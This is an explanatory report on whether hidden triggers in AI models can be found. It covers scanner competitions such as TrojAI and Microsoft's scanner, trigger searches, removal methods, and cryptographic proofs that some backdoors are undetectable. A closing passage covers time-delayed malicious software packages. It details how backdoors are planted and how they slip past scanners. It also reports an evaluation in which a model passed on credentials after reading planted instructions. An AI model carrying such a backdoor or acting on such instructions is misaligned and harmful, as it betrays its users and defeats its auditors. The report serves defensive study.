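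Some public models contain planted triggers that their makers have disclosed. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the makers of the Gaperon models trained them with harmless triggers for safety research. When Microsoft published its work on editing a few neurons in November 2026, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* that nobody had observed the technique in a real attack.

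This record is too limited to show that such backdoors are rare. A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no incident to investigate. Even after an agent does harm, investigators may not be able to tell the cause from its logs, since an agent whose weights contain no backdoor can take the same actions after reading malicious instructions in an email or web page. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation in which one DeepSeek model tried to pass on credentials in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 systems tested. The evaluation measured how easily planted instructions misled each system, so the result is not evidence that anyone had put a backdoor in the DeepSeek model.

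To confirm a real case, investigators would have to find a trigger that reliably switches the model's behavior and then show that somebody put it there on purpose. Proving intent may be harder than finding the trigger, because models also learn faulty shortcuts by accident, and Reese and colleagues warn that these make it difficult to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

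## Can scanners find a hidden trigger before a model is used?

Scanners work from the model file, which the auditor has in full, so they don't have to rely on a test that happens to include the trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that would activate the backdoor. Both have done well in some controlled tests, mostly against fairly simple backdoors.

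### How TrojAI compared scanners

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into rounds by task, such as classifying images, spotting malware or answering questions. In each round, research teams received some labeled models to practice on. They then submitted their scanners to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them offline on hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that handing over the test models would have let teams solve cases by hand, when the aim was to develop automatic tools.

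A scanner gives each model a suspicion score. TrojAI came to judge scanners mainly by a measure called ROC-AUC. If someone picks one backdoored model and one clean model at random, ROC-AUC is the probability that the backdoored one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

ROC-AUC = *P*(*s*(backdoored) > *s*(clean))

A perfect scanner has a ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. The measure does not depend on the cutoff score at which an auditor would reject a model. This makes scanners easy to compare, but a high ROC-AUC does not show how many clean models an auditor would wrongly reject at a given cutoff.

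### Weight analysis

A backdoor might leave a trace in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each possible label. A backdoored classifier must give the attacker's chosen label to almost any image with the trigger, so a much wider range of image features has to lead to that label than to the others. In many common designs, this makes the sum of that label's weights unusually large. One TrojAI team added up each row and applied a standard statistical test for outliers to the sums.

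Other traces are fainter, so auditors usually train a second program to recognize them:

1. They collect many models of the same kind and label each one as clean or backdoored.
2. They reduce each model to a list of features, such as the average and largest weights in each layer.
3. They train a classifier to separate the two groups by these features.
4. They compute the same features for the suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability that it has a backdoor.

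The last step is fast, so this method suits a first check of a large repository. The main obstacle is the collection in step 1. It takes a lot of computing to build, and the result may not work on other kinds of models.

In two TrojAI rounds on models that locate objects in images, a simple weight-analysis method scored a ROC-AUC of 0.96 in August 2022 but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, in February 2023. The first round used two model designs and one dataset, while the second used several of each. ODSCAN, a scanner based on trigger inversion, scored 0.95 and 0.93 in the same two rounds.

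Weight analysis also gets weaker as models grow. A large network doing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, and Reese and colleagues found that a backdoor can blend into them. Compressing a model can hide a backdoor or create patterns that resemble one. Detection is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known public model, because the auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Even then, the analysis gives only a probability that a backdoor exists and doesn't identify a trigger to test.

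### Trigger inversion

For an image classifier, trigger inversion usually works like this:

1. The auditor takes some clean images and picks a wrong label that an attacker might want.
2. The scanner adds a small pattern to the images and calculates how to change the pattern so that the wrong label becomes more likely.
3. It repeats this adjustment many times, until the pattern works reliably or the search stalls.
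4. It tries other labels, then flags the model if it has found a pattern that is small and effective enough to look planted.

Scanning a model for a hidden trigger requires its weights, some representative inputs and a lot of computing. When the TrojAI teams first had to scan object-detection models, several existing scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, and the time limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same label, or if the trigger looks like ordinary data.

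Triggers are harder to find in text than in images, because a scanner can adjust a pixel gradually but can only replace a word or leave it alone. BAIT, a scanner that a Purdue University team developed during TrojAI, therefore looks for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the model's vocabulary to ordinary prompts, as a possible start of the hidden sentence, and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. It can only find backdoors that produce a fixed text, so it would not find one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

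### Perfect scores on a small test

In TrojAI's April 2024 round, four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on a hidden test set of only 12 language models, each with 7 billion parameters. If six of the models were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still pass all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence about how often the scanners would raise false alarms, although they are good evidence that the scanners could tell the clean models in this set from those with triggers.

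The backdoors were also unusually strong, because the testers accepted only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker may settle for a lower success rate, particularly if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. Reese and colleagues therefore ran the four winning scanners on 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level. The results varied widely, and the worst scanner did about as well as random guessing.

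In an earlier round on question-answering models, testers also replaced the strong backdoors with much weaker ones, but the typical scanner's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to find. Still, a scanner that does well on strong backdoors may miss weak ones, and an auditor doesn't know which kind an attacker has used.

The teams' scanners also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of one round instead of general signs of a backdoor. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and so improve their scores on the hidden models by trial and error. NIST held back another set of models to check for this. The scanners worked fairly well across different model designs but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Combining scanners from several teams worked better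 than combining those from one team, though the gain did not always hold on the models NIST had held back.

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program did not cover. An organization choosing a leading model in late 2026 would be relying on results from much smaller models.

### Clean models that look backdoored

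False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. To investigate them, researchers at Johns Hopkins University identified the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged with their best scanners. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the rounds they examined. In one round, there were 36 out of 252.

Some of these models may contain natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts. The researchers tested this idea on traffic-sign classifiers by computing small patches that would make each model misread a sign. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the most effective patches aimed at signs that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Apart from these rediscoveries, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models.

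Finding an input that reliably fools a model does not prove sabotage, because the weakness may be accidental. An adopter might reject the model anyway, since an accidental weakness can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

The clean models that scanners misjudged had often undergone more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it harder to fool. This pattern did not appear in every round, and the researchers had not established that the training caused the errors. If it did, scanners would be more likely to wrongly flag models whose developers had tried to make them robust.

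### Microsoft's scanner

Instead of trying every possible phrase, the scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 searches text that it gets the model to reproduce from its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. **Leaking training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. The planted trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.
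2. **Finding candidate strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. **Scoring the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal processing changes.
4. **Trying the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers sharply.

The score in step 3 is an average over a set of prompts *P*:

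*L*(*x*) = (1/|*P*|) × Σ [*γ* *L*ₐₜₜₙ(*x*, *p*) + *δ* *L*ₑₙₜ(*x*, *p*) + *ζ* *L*_div(*x*, *p*)]

Here *x* is the candidate and *p* is a prompt. A low total marks the candidate as a possible trigger. The attention term, *L*ₐₜₜₙ, measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the words of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to handle almost separately from the rest of the input. The entropy term, *L*ₑₙₜ, measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls when a trigger restricts the model to a narrow set of outputs. The last term, *L*_div, measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each term.

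The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had made itself. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and in the other six it made the model write insecure code. The table also shows the detection rates the team measured for BAIT.

| Model | Fixed sentence: Microsoft's scanner | Fixed sentence: BAIT | Insecure code: Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
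| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 43% | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 77% | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Total** | **36 of 41 (88%)** | | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

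The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came close to flagging one of them, because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers unusually alike. The team checked the clean models only for the fixed-sentence kind of backdoor, so the false-alarm rate for the insecure-code kind is unknown.

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests, partly because it often selected strings that scored higher than the real planted sentence. Each team tested its scanner mostly on models it had prepared itself, so neither comparison is independent.

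In three of the five misses on the fixed-sentence task, the scanner's top candidate trigger was a fragment of the hostile sentence. The fragment did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, although a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not on the list.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work mainly concerns fixed triggers, rather than triggers that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model rented over the internet.

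Half of the examples used to create each fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned, which probably encouraged the model to memorize the poisoned ones. It is unclear whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents as readily if they were mixed into billions of words of ordinary training text. The scanner also needs a way to recognize a harmful change. Its last step tests only for near-identical answers or for a rise in insecure code, and the team set the scoring weights differently for the two. A backdoor that made a model subtly favor one company would need another test.

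### When the auditor knows what to look for

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still have a particular harm in mind, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests. Hughes and colleagues studied this situation in July 2026 with their ToxScreen collection of backdoored models. In their setup, the auditor has the model's weights but not its training data or a clean version of the model.

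Researchers tried four ways of drawing out a backdoor. Three were gradient-based searches, which start with a short string and keep replacing its tokens to make the unwanted behavior more likely. None of the three ever recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are other strings that made the model misbehave and can also work on models without a backdoor.

The fourth method, a token look-up, tries strings one at a time. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

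This shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but not that an auditor would think to try it, since the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real auditor would not know.

The difficulty of searching for a trigger depends on its length. An auditor could be sure of testing a single-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. Two-token triggers drawn from the same list would require testing 576 million candidates and generating about 86 billion answers. Some of the backdoors in the collection have no fixed phrase and respond to a writing style or to any discussion of a certain person.

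A trigger can also be hard to pick out when many unrelated tokens have the same effect. In one 8-billion-parameter model, half of the unrelated tokens broke down the model's refusals at least 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. That seems a fair reason not to use the model, but poor safety training could also make it this easy to mislead.

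To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and the behavior in question. They call this quantity *σ*₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate *c*:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(with *c*) / *σ*₁(without *c*)

A planted trigger seems to bypass the model's usual refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. This is promising, but the paper's method section gives a cutoff of 0.70, while its results use 0.80. A fair test would fix the cutoff in advance and apply it to new models.

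### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how many public models have backdoors, but suppose, for illustration, that a repository holds 100,000 models and 10 of them are backdoored. A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 9 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

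In general, if *b* is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The next table keeps the same repository and detection rate but varies the false-alarm rate. The last column uses the 3/*n* rule to show how many clean models a scanner must check without a false alarm to support each rate.

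| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Clean models needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% | 30,000 |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The actual rate may well be far lower, but 13 models are too few to establish that.

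A scanner's flags are more reliable when an auditor already has reason to suspect a model. If one model in ten from some source were backdoored, 91% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. A clean result also lowers the chance that a model is backdoored, in the illustrative repository from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoors actually present, which is doubtful if an attacker has designed them to evade that scanner.

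Running a slower scanner on the models that a fast one flags could reduce false alarms. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 backdoored and 10 clean models would remain. But TrojAI's results suggest that the mistakes are not independent, because some clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams. A scanner that supplies a candidate trigger may help more, because a person can then test the trigger on the model. This would quickly rule out some false alarms, but not those caused by natural trojans.

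### Removing a backdoor

Someone who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI measured repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the proportional drop in the attack success rate (ASR) by the share of normal accuracy that remains:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Fidelity is the share of the attack success rate that a repair removes, multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A perfect repair scores 1. One method for image classifiers, which corrects the model's internal signals as it processes each image, scored above 0.9. Language models were harder to repair, and the best score for them on a published leaderboard was about 0.52.

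Another TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, retrains a model on randomly labeled data until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task by training on a small clean dataset. It did well in its developers' tests on image and text models. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. Repairing a model that had no backdoor also makes it perform worse for no benefit.

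Deleting part of the network is no more dependable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, backdoors designed to stop models from refusing requests still worked about 10% of the time, down from about 21%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative worked more often after the researchers removed 90% of a component, even though the models' general knowledge scores had dropped to the level of guessing.

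Replacing a downloaded model is usually safer than repairing it. Repair makes more sense for an organization that has spent heavily on fine-tuning and cannot easily start again.

### A test that could settle the question

It is still an open question whether auditors can find dormant behavior in a fixed model, and another small test on familiar backdoors would not settle it. A better test would keep TrojAI's hidden models and independent referee, but have different people build the backdoors and the scanners. The backdoor builders would know how the published scanners work and try to evade them. The scanner developers would have to submit a final version before seeing any of the models.

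The models would need to be as large as those organizations now use, and some would need to run inside agents. Some backdoors should have weak triggers or triggers based on meaning, and some should cause harm without producing a fixed sentence. The referee would report how many backdoors each scanner found at a false-alarm rate of, say, 1 in 10,000, and how many flags came with a working trigger.

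Supporting a claim of a rate that low takes about 30,000 clean models. At TrojAI's former limit of 10 minutes per model, scanning them would take 5,000 machine-hours, which is affordable, though large models would take longer. Building that many large models would cost far too much, so the referee would probably have to use public ones. Nobody can guarantee that all of these are clean, so someone would have to investigate every model the scanner flagged.

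If scanners found nearly all backdoors, even those planted by determined attackers, one audit of a fixed model would usually be enough, except against the kinds of backdoors that cryptographic proofs show are undetectable. If determined attackers regularly got past the scanners, a clean scan would mainly rule out careless or outdated attacks, and an adopter with much to lose would also have to restrict or monitor the model.

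## Mathematical limits on detecting backdoors

The limits Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 apply to every possible scanner, but they depend on what the auditor can examine and how an honest trainer would have produced the model.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two trainers. An honest one follows an agreed training procedure and delivers a model *h*. A dishonest one delivers a model *h*′ and keeps a secret key, which lets its holder alter an input slightly so that *h*′ changes its answer. A detector *D* is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector that runs in a feasible time satisfies

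|*P*(*D*(*h*′) = 1) − *P*(*D*(*h*) = 1)| ≤ *ν*(*k*).

Here *k* is the security parameter, which governs the length of the secret key, and *ν*(*k*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *k*. "Feasible" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*.

The first probability is the scanner's detection rate *d*, and the second is its false-alarm rate *f*. If the two are equal, the earlier formula for the share of flags that are correct becomes

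*bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = *b*.

A flag then carries no information about whether a model has such a backdoor. If one model in 10,000 has one, the rate among flagged models is also one in 10,000. The scanner's ROC-AUC would be about 0.5, the same as guessing. But the definition describes what happens as *k* grows, so it gives no exact figure for a particular scanner and model.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the detector also has a complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property because an auditor with the weights can also run every black-box test.

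### When the auditor can only query the model

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. They are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce.

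The backdoored model in the proof gives the same outputs as the honestly trained one unless the input contains a valid signature. To detect a difference, a tester would have to submit such an input, which would require forging a signature. A reliable test would therefore break the signature scheme, contradicting the assumption that the scheme is secure.

In a simpler version, the trigger is a secret pattern of *k* bits, and a given input matches it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For *k* = 128, an auditor who ran a million tests a second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of finding the trigger.

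The signature version is also non-replicable, meaning that people who have seen triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. Blocking the inputs used in one attack would not stop later attacks that use different inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that an auditor who has the weights may be able to spot the part of the network that checks signatures. Without such an inspection, further training may not remove the backdoor. They prove that someone can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

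### When the auditor has the weights

The 2022 white-box results are much narrower. They cover networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. One such method, random Fourier features, produces a classifier of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))).

The vectors *g*ᵢ come from a normal distribution, the *b*ᵢ are random shifts, and training determines only the *w*ᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and follows the procedure exactly, except that it draws the *g*ᵢ from a rigged distribution.

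Suppose someone had a working detector for this backdoor and a list of vectors, but didn't know whether the vectors came from the normal distribution or the rigged one. They could use the vectors as the hidden layer, train the output layer as usual, and run the detector on the finished model. The model would have the backdoor if and only if the vectors came from the rigged distribution, so the detector's output would also reveal their source.

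Anyone who could tell the two distributions apart could in turn solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points. Nobody knows a fast way to do this when the grid has many dimensions, even with a quantum computer, and cryptographers rely on this difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Detecting the backdoor is therefore at least as hard as solving these lattice problems.

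A second white-box result covers networks with a random hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. It assumes the computational hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern among only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

Both results hold even if the auditor has the training data and sees the random numbers. They also undermine certificates of robustness, because a trainer could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input would cause an error.

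With these backdoors, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can trigger others. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Developers usually set a network's layers at random and then train all of them, and it was unknown whether the backdoor would survive that training.

Later work has tried to cover more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution, so the auditor knows how an honest model's weights are distributed. The trained weights of a large language model follow no known distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to already trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues study a statistical form of undetectability, in which honest and backdoored models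 are so alike that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* discusses an earlier backdoor design for language models that has a weaker property than full white-box undetectability. No efficient auditor can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but an auditor might still find signs of the backdoor without being able to demonstrate the harm.

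### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks, provided that trainers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. A company might do this to protect its designs or to stop people from extracting private training data from the weights.

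The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee is not enough for the proof on its own, because a backdoored model and one without a backdoor give different outputs for some inputs.

The proof therefore uses a third model, which contains a lock that has no key. Nothing can open the lock, so this model always gives the same answers as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two impossible to tell apart. The backdoored model contains a lock that has a key, but standard cryptography makes it infeasible to tell a lock with a key from one without. An efficient auditor therefore cannot distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one once the trainer has obfuscated them.

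For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that a steganographic function exists, meaning a way to hide a secret code in a prompt and recover it exactly. They need this assumption because text lacks the fine numerical details that an attacker can alter unnoticed in a classifier's inputs. They do not build such a function, but they give deliberate typing errors as an illustration. Using a second language model to correct such errors would be a simple defense, but they expect that an attacker could adapt.

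| Result | Training it covers | What the auditor has | What it assumes | Can observers make new triggered inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random-feature backdoors, 2022 | One random hidden layer, with only the output layer trained | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Yes |
| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | Any, followed by obfuscation | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |
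| Obfuscated language models, 2024 | Any, followed by obfuscation | Weights | The same, plus a steganographic function | Not settled |

Cryptographers have candidate methods for indistinguishability obfuscation, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls it impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. The theorem also compares a backdoored model only with obfuscated honest models, so an adopter who refuses obfuscated models avoids the problem. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could plant white-box undetectable backdoors under every training procedure.

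### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if nobody can find it. The 2022 paper suggests running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

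In their 2024 paper on oblivious defense, Goldwasser and colleagues use a different idea, from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo *n* (keeping only the remainder after division by *n*) is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. There is at least a 55% chance that all three answers are right, so repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

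The same approach can neutralize a backdoor if the true answers have enough structure. The paper proves this for three classes of function:

- **Linear functions.** To get a clean answer for an input *x*\*, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line with *x*\* and extends the line through the two answers. The attacker may choose *x*\* but not the two points, each of which is distributed like an ordinary input. The defender repeats this and takes the median.
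- **Polynomials.** The method is the same but uses more points and fits a curve.
- **Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs.** With inputs coded as 1 and −1, any such function is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. It is Fourier-heavy if every weight that is not zero has at least a certain size. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from clean data to build a new model.

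For linear functions, the defender needs no new data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables *n*. However, the answer is less precise than the suspect model. To guarantee an answer within *δ* of the ideal one, the basic method needs a model that is usually within *δ*/(20*n*) of the truth, so with 100 variables the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the answer. For polynomials of degree *d*, precision falls by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ, or roughly 700 million for 100 variables and degree 3.

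These guarantees require no trust in the model, and the defender can check its accuracy with a modest sample. But the defender must know that the true answers are close to one of these classes and that the inputs are spread evenly over the range of possible inputs. Real loan applications are unlikely to be spread this way, and writing text or code is far from any of the three classes. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when the true answers have no structure, a defender who can only query the model gains essentially nothing over training a new one.

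### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The attackers in the 2022 and 2024 theorems tamper with random numbers or alter the model directly. Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned data instead. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that such backdoors lack cryptographic protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

If training on examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers produces a model that recognizes new triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the model misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, the defender's reconstructed rule is wrong on a share of inputs no greater than the larger of *ε*₁ and *ε*₀. Poisoning therefore cannot install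 a rule that is too hard to learn from labeled examples.

The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and knows the training method, and that the whole backdoor is inside the model. It also assumes that the attacker's random numbers and settings do not depend on the rule, and that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later be used. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who optimizes the examples themselves around a secret key.

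The defender must also have labeled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs. An auditor usually has no examples of triggers before adoption. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident.

To test the theory, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to output a fixed hostile sentence in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of each original model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training on 10,000 triggers; guessing would give 50%. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages.

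| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum of 16 numbers with secret weights, modulo 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the secret weighted sum, the backdoored models were 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorized the examples without learning the rule. This supports the claim that rules too hard for the defender are also too hard to plant. But 16 numbers are too few for serious cryptography, and the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning did not learn this rule.

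In another experiment, closer to an auditor's position, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers. When the trigger had one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the hostile sentence that the trigger produced, which an auditor may not know.

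Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, so it does not prove that auditors can detect poisoned models. The 2022 paper says existing statistical defenses suggest that data poisoning would probably fail its strict test of undetectability, but it does not prove this.

### How far the theorems reach

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, provided that the cryptographic assumptions hold. The black-box proof applies to any training procedure, while the white-box proofs cover only obfuscated models or particular kinds of network.

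Some backdoors can be detected. Scanners have recovered planted triggers from many test models, and the secret-pattern backdoor in the 2022 paper is visible to anyone who examines the network's structure.

It is not known whether the backdoors attackers use are undetectable, because there are no publicly confirmed cases to examine. For an ordinary large language model whose weights are public, there is no general proof that detection is impossible or that it will succeed. The difficulty of detection depends heavily on the attacker's role, because someone who can only slip documents into the training data has fewer options than the model's trainer, who also controls the random numbers and the weights.

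For an auditor who did not train the model, the theorems matter most when the model is rented. The black-box theorem then applies no matter how the provider trained the model, so no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. Restricting what the model can do is safer than relying on more tests.

An auditor who has the model's weights still has good reason to run a scanner. The theorems limit what a clean scan can prove, but they do not weaken a finding that comes with a working trigger. The auditor should be wary of obfuscated weights, because they would make a strong kind of backdoor possible and ordinary inspection harder.

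If the client can set terms before training starts, it can supply the random numbers itself or have several independent servers generate them together. This would block the 2022 white-box backdoors, which depend on the trainer choosing those numbers. The trainer would still have to prove that it used the numbers it was given, and producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

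After an attack, investigators may have some of the inputs that triggered the backdoor. With enough of them, they could reconstruct the trigger rule of a poisoned model and use it to filter inputs. These examples would not help them recognize the next trigger for a signature backdoor unless they had also found the signature check in the weights. Investigators may not know which kind of backdoor they face, so if they cannot reconstruct the rule, withdrawing the model is safer than continuing to use it with the known triggers blocked.

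## Software packages that turn harmful later

Program code is easier to read than a model's weights, but people have still missed harmful code, either because nobody read as far as the harmful lines or because the code they read differed from the code they installed.

### Time bombs set for 2027 and 2028

In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. In *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, Pandya (2025) traced them to one account, which had published twelve packages in 2023 and 2024. The other three were genuine, and Pandya thinks they were meant to make the account look trustworthy. The nine malicious packages had 9,488 downloads, though download counts usually include automated copying as well as real users.

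Most of the nine packages helped programs work with databases. Their hidden code compared the current date with a fixed trigger date on every query. The trigger date was 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in others for SQL Server, PostgreSQL and SQLite. The packages did everything they advertised until their trigger date, after which each query would have about a one-in-five chance of shutting down the whole program without an error message.

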